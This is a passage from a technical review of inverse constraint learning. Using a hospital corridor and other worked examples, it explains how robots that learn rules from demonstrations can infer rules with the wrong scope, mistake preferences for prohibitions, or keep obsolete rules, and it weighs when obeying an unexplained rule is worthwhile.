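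When $m$ is zero, no number of demonstrations changes the odds, so whatever the learner believes about the rule has to come from somewhere else. The library of plausible constraints that Scobee and Sastry mention would reduce false rules, but it wouldn't help the learner find the ban on the upper bridge, because the walks provide no evidence for it. Someone would have to give the ban a higher starting probability.

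Suppose a ranger tells the learner that there is a 90% chance of a lion on the upper bridge. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 then takes 44 walks over the lower bridge, instead of 166 without the warning. The warning alone gives odds of 9 to 1, so a sensible robot would stay off the upper bridge before seeing a single walk. Lindner and colleagues' method in effect applies the same warning to everything outside the range of the demonstrations, by treating it as unsafe. This protects the robot from dangers nobody mentioned, but it also leaves the robot stranded when the lower bridge floods and the upper one is safe.

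A mistaken warning is hard to correct. If the ranger is wrong and there is no lion, only a walk over the upper bridge would prove it, but people will still take the lower bridge because it is quicker. Ten such walks raise the learner's belief in the lion from 90% to about 91.5%.

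## What goes wrong when the learner knows the rule but not the reason?

Suppose hospital porters avoid corridor B whenever a leaking roof wets its floor, and a robot learns from recordings of their routes. The detour takes three minutes longer, so the robot easily detects that they avoid the corridor, but it doesn't know about the water. Someone who knew about the water would expect the same danger on any wet floor, would still run through corridor B to escape a fire, and would use it again once the roof was mended. The robot can't tell whether the porters were avoiding a danger or just preferred the other route.

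### A rule attached to the wrong feature

A learned constraint can refer only to features the learner has. If the robot's data include position but not water, the nearest rule it can learn is to stay out of corridor B. Whether it learns even that depends on which mornings the recordings cover. Suppose the floor is wet on 30% of mornings, and the porters use the corridor on every dry morning and never on a wet one:

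| Recordings | Kind of constraint | What the robot learns | Mornings it crosses a wet floor in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet mornings only | Hard | Never use B | 0% |
| All mornings | Hard | No rule about B | 30% |
| All mornings | Soft | Use B on at most 70% of mornings | 21% |

In the first row, the robot is safe in corridor B but makes needless detours when the corridor is dry, and it still walks through puddles elsewhere. In the last row, it uses the corridor as often as the porters do but ignores the weather, so it goes on the wrong mornings. The learner therefore tends to infer a rule with the wrong scope when the hazard is fixed, and may infer no rule when the hazard comes and goes.

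A water sensor would help only if the recordings don't always show water in the same place. If corridor B is wet in every recording and no other corridor ever is, "avoid water" and "avoid corridor B" forbid the same trajectories, so the two constraints have equal likelihood.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, apply ICL to a robot bartender with a rule that depends on how people feel. In five virtual-reality demonstrations, people kept the arm away from the customer and avoided large sweeping movements, especially from above, which a customer might find aggressive. The learner had to estimate 15 numbers. Eleven described the counter, the cabinet and the angles at which the drink wouldn't spill, and the other four were the edges of a box the arm must not enter.

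Nothing in this model represents the customer's alarm. The learner could express the rule because the researchers had chosen a box to represent it. If the customer moved to another stool, a box with fixed edges would stay where it was. A fast jab that stopped just short of the box would obey the rule but still frighten the customer.

The transfer tests by Anwar and colleagues had a similar limit. When they moved a constraint from the Ant robot to the Point robot, the classifier used only horizontal position. This suited a hidden boundary that stayed at −3, but they didn't test a boundary that moved.

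Lindner and colleagues came closer to testing a changed hazard. Their learner saw demonstrations among very defensive drivers, then had to drive among very aggressive ones. The policies produced by their method, CoCoRL, remained safe, though in some runs the car stood still. Stored copies of the demonstrated policies became unsafe. The learner's features included crashes and leaving the road, and a limit on crashes still applies when the other cars behave differently. But the researchers supplied those features, and they list the need for a suitable set as one of the method's main limitations.

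### When the expert sees more than the learner

Imitation learning researchers often call a variable a *hidden confounder* if it affects the expert's surroundings or actions but is missing from the recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) studies learners whose sensory inputs differ from the expert's. It gives a criterion for when imitation is possible, and shows that learners can sometimes succeed even when the criterion fails by using quantitative information from the expert's trajectories.

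*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) divides the hidden variables at time $t$ into two parts:

$$u_t=(u_t^{o},\,u_t^{\varepsilon}).$$

The expert can see $u_t^{o}$ but not $u_t^{\varepsilon}$, and the learner sees neither. In the porters' case, the water is part of $u_t^{o}$, while a draught that pushes both the trolley and the porter to the left would be part of $u_t^{\varepsilon}$. The learner should try to reconstruct what the porters knew about the water without copying the effects of the draught as if they were intended.

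An *instrumental variable*, which is related to the present state but not to the present noise, can separate the two. Noise at widely separated times is often independent, so earlier parts of a trajectory can serve as the instrument. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses the history to infer what the expert could see and learns a policy that depends on that history.

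This could help the hospital robot if the recordings contain traces of what the porters knew. A porter who starts down corridor B and turns back has probably seen water, so the learner can predict that the porter won't try again a minute later. But a robot that can't see water has no reason to turn back, so its own history won't contain that clue. These three works aim to copy an expert's policy and don't test constraint learning, but they are relevant to ICL because a constraint learner lacks the same information.

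### A preference mistaken for a prohibition

Scobee and Sastry's method treats an avoided shortcut as evidence of a rule because the nominal reward makes the shortcut attractive. If that reward leaves out something the expert enjoys, the method can infer a rule that doesn't exist.

Take a woman who walks to work. The route through the market takes six minutes and the route along the river takes nine. The nominal reward is −1 per minute, but she also likes the river, and the view is worth six minutes to her. On ten mornings out of ten, she walks by the river. With $\beta=1$ and even odds to begin with, the learner's conclusion depends on how much it thinks the view is worth:

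| Assumed value of the view | Reward, market | Reward, river | Chance of choosing the river without a rule | Odds that the market is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −9 | 4.7% | 17 trillion to 1 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 50% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 6 (correct) | −6 | −3 | 95.3% | 1.6 to 1 |

If the learner assumes the wrong reward, more walks only make it more confident in a rule that doesn't exist. With the right reward, forbidding the market would add 0.05 nats per walk, which is below Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so their learner would not forbid it.

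A habit can have the same effect as a preference. Gaurav and colleagues hypothesize that if their demonstrators were suboptimal, the method would learn alternative constraints that make the demonstrations optimal, but they didn't test this.

Peng and Billard argue that assuming a known reward is reasonable in many robotics applications, where the aim may be the shortest path or time. The assumption is fair for a program built to minimise distance but less convincing for people, who may take a longer route to buy coffee.

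A wrong reward can also hide a real rule. If the learner underestimates how attractive the market is, it won't be surprised that people avoid it. Something like this happened when Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward in CF-KKT, their counterfactual method, with a neural network, and not only in the HalfCheetah test mentioned earlier. The table shows average violations in each 1,000-step episode:

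| Robot and hidden rule | True reward | Network fitted to reward values | Network also fitted to reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

Violations rose for all five when the network matched only the reward values. The reward earned also rose for HalfCheetah and Walker, as would happen if the learned constraint had become too lax. The reward fell for Hopper and for the Ant with a limit on joint speeds, so both results were worse in those two cases.

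This experiment tests ICL directly but covers only part of the problem. The network approximated the correct reward, so the experiment doesn't test a reward that omits a preference altogether. Counting violations also doesn't show how many harmless actions the learner wrongly forbade.

### Learning the reward and the rule together

If the nominal reward may be wrong, the learner could try to infer it along with the constraint. This brings back the ambiguity that a known reward was meant to reduce, so, as Gaurav and colleagues point out, the learner needs a way to choose between combinations of reward and constraint.

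Chou and colleagues (2020) handle the ambiguity cautiously. Their learner knows the form of the demonstrator's cost but not all its weights, so it considers every combination of weights and constraint that satisfies the KKT conditions, the optimality conditions described earlier. It certifies a state as safe or unsafe only if that label holds in every combination. Uncertainty about the cost can only reduce what the learner can prove, because it adds explanations to rule out.

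They tested two families of costs on the same demonstrations around a box-shaped obstacle. The first had only two unknown weights:

$$c(\xi)=\sum_{t}\big(a\,h_t^{2}+b\,v_t^{2}\big),\qquad -5\le a,b\le 5 .$$

Here $h_t$ and $v_t$ are the horizontal and vertical distances moved in step $t$, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights. If both weights are negative, the demonstrator prefers long paths. Such a demonstrator could have produced the same detours in an empty room, so the learner could not certify anything as safe or unsafe. The second family had 20 unknown weights, but all were positive, so every cost in it penalised long paths. The learner recovered the obstacle exactly with that family.

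The number of unknown weights therefore mattered less than the preferences they allowed. Likewise, if a learner allows for the possibility that the woman by the river loves scenery, it can't prove that the market is forbidden. It may conclude this if it rules out such a preference, but that conclusion depends on an assumption someone made before seeing any walks.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches the related conclusion that the expert's reward can be identified exactly if the set of possible rewards is suitably restricted. Among other things, the restriction has to prevent a safety cost from being mistaken for part of the reward.

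MOCI, which learns several people's preferences and their shared constraints, uses the demonstrations to fit weights for different kinds of terrain. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* calls the choice of stopping threshold arguably the most critical step. If the threshold is too low, the method may forbid a tile that the experts "simply disliked". If it is too high, the method misses real walls.

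In tests on a five-by-five grid with thresholds from 0.01 to 2 nats, the highest threshold gave the fewest false prohibitions. But by the earlier formula for the gain from a constraint, the learner accepts a rule at that threshold only if people who didn't know the rule would break it at least 86% of the time. The learner could still mistake a strong dislike that the terrain weights don't capture for a rule, and it would miss a real ban on a less tempting tile.

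MOCI also requires knowing how many types of demonstrator there are. If the assumed number is too small, the method may fit a single distorted reward to different preferences, which brings back the original problem.

### What if obeying the rule does more harm?

A fire breaks out on the robot's usual detour while corridor B is wet. A person would cross the wet floor, but a robot with a hard constraint on corridor B has no permitted way out, because a hard constraint applies however bad the alternative is.

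The recordings are unlikely to correct this. If they contain no fires, the learner has no evidence about what porters would do in one. If they show a porter escaping a fire through corridor B, a method whose constraints must fit every demonstration has to drop the rule, unless its states include whether there is a fire. In that case, it can forbid corridor B only when there is no fire.

A soft constraint limits average cost, which allows exceptions but doesn't determine when they should happen. Suppose porters cross the wet floor on one trip in a hundred, always to escape a fire. The constraint lets the robot cross equally often, and the robot will cross when doing so gains the most nominal reward. If that reward depends only on travel time, the robot will cross to avoid the longest detours. It would reserve its crossings for fires only if the nominal reward included the harm from fire.

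*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) gives each restricted action, state or feature its own cost instead of banning it outright. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) also learns soft constraints, so an agent can balance its goal against a rule somewhat as people do. It notes that constraints often depend on earlier events, which can make them difficult or impossible to encode in a reward function.

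If breaking each rule carries a penalty, the agent can break a minor rule to avoid a much larger loss. But, as with learned penalties, ordinary demonstrations give only a lower bound on the penalty, here the three points the porters lose by taking the detour. Penalties of 5 and 5,000 both fit every ordinary trip, but if being caught in the fire would lose 500 points, the robot would cross with a penalty of 5 and stay with a penalty of 5,000.

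Liu and colleagues describe another option, a cost that depends on the whole trajectory. Such a cost could express "stay out unless the alarm has sounded", but the learner would still need evidence that the alarm changes whether entry is allowed.

### Rules that outlive the danger

After someone repairs the roof, corridor B stays in the constraint set because nothing in the set refers to the leak. The robot keeps taking the detour, so it never collects evidence that the corridor floor is now dry.

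New recordings of porters using the corridor would help, but the learner must decide how to combine them with the old ones. Under Scobee and Sastry's strict likelihood, one new crossing removes the rule at once. A Bayesian learner may drop the rule too slowly. In the earlier example, where each detour multiplied the odds of a rule by about 3.5 and each shortcut divided them by about 15, a learner that had seen 100 detours would need to see 47 shortcuts before it considered the rule less likely than not.

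The learner could give older evidence less weight. If every new trip reduced the weight of everything before it by 10%, four crossings would be enough to overturn an obsolete rule. But the learner would also forget valid rules that people rarely have occasion to demonstrate. After 30 trips between other wards, which provide no evidence about corridor B, the odds in favor of the rule would fall from about 300,000 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

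Keeping the constraint separate from the reward makes an obsolete rule easier to remove. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that ignores the constraints and fits a single reward. With suitable regularisation, that reward is the task reward minus a Lagrange penalty of the kind described earlier. It explains the expert's behaviour under the constraint but can fail to generalise once the constraint is gone. After the repair, the agent would keep avoiding corridor B as if the porters disliked it. With an explicit constraint set, someone who knows about the repair can delete one entry and leave the rest of the task unchanged.

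That person needs to know which entry was there because of the leak. Liu and colleagues mention that real constraints can vary with time and circumstances, but a list of forbidden places doesn't show which entries are temporary.

### Is it safer to obey anyway?

There is a good argument for keeping a rule that nobody can explain. Obeying it unnecessarily costs a few minutes, while breaking it could kill someone. Let $q$ be the probability that entering the forbidden place causes harm, $H$ the size of the harm, and $G$ the reward given up by staying out. If staying out has no other cost, it is better to obey the rule when

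$$qH>G .$$

The detour around corridor B lowers the robot's score by 3 points. If a fall lowers it by 1,000, the robot should take the detour whenever the chance of a fall is above 0.3%. It doesn't need to be confident that the rule is right, or know what the rule is for, as long as someone can roughly estimate $q$ and $H$.

Lindner and colleagues' Corollary 1 supports this kind of caution, since it means that any policy outside their safe set might be unsafe. But it doesn't give the probability of harm, and a learner that rejects every such policy may do very little, like the cars that stopped in front of the crossroads.

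It is easy to mistake the probability that a rule exists for $q$. In the river example, the learner gave odds of 17 trillion to 1 that the market was forbidden, but the chance of harm there was close to zero. Even if a rule is real, the danger behind it may have moved or gone. If there is a 99% chance that the porters were following a safety rule but only a 5% chance that its reason still applies, then $q$ is at most about 5%.

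A learner that doesn't know the rule's purpose also has trouble estimating the size of the harm. If we set $H$ to a million to be safe, a chance of three in a million is enough to justify the same detour, and almost every unfamiliar place becomes off limits. Methods based on how familiar a state is don't require a choice of $H$, but they don't separate mild harms from severe ones. In SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, the penalty depends on how closely a state resembles the demonstrations, so two equally unfamiliar states get the same penalty even if one is a puddle and the other an open lift shaft.

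The inequality also covers only one trip. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the roof still leaks, and that the robot will certainly fall if it does. The expected harm from crossing is 100 points, so the detour is better today. But if the robot will make this trip 1,000 more times, a single test crossing could be worthwhile, because the same expected harm comes with a 90% chance of saving about 3,000 points in later detours. This reasoning works only if the harm is recoverable. If a fall could kill a patient, somebody should inspect the floor instead.

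Staying out can be dangerous too. If the detour has its own probability of harm $q'$ and its own size of harm $H'$, the condition becomes

$$qH>G+q'H' .$$

Suppose the detour goes through corridor C, which has a 30% chance of being wet. The expected harm there is 300 points, compared with 100 in corridor B. A robot that has learned only that the porters avoided B would treat C as the safer route and take it, although C is more dangerous.
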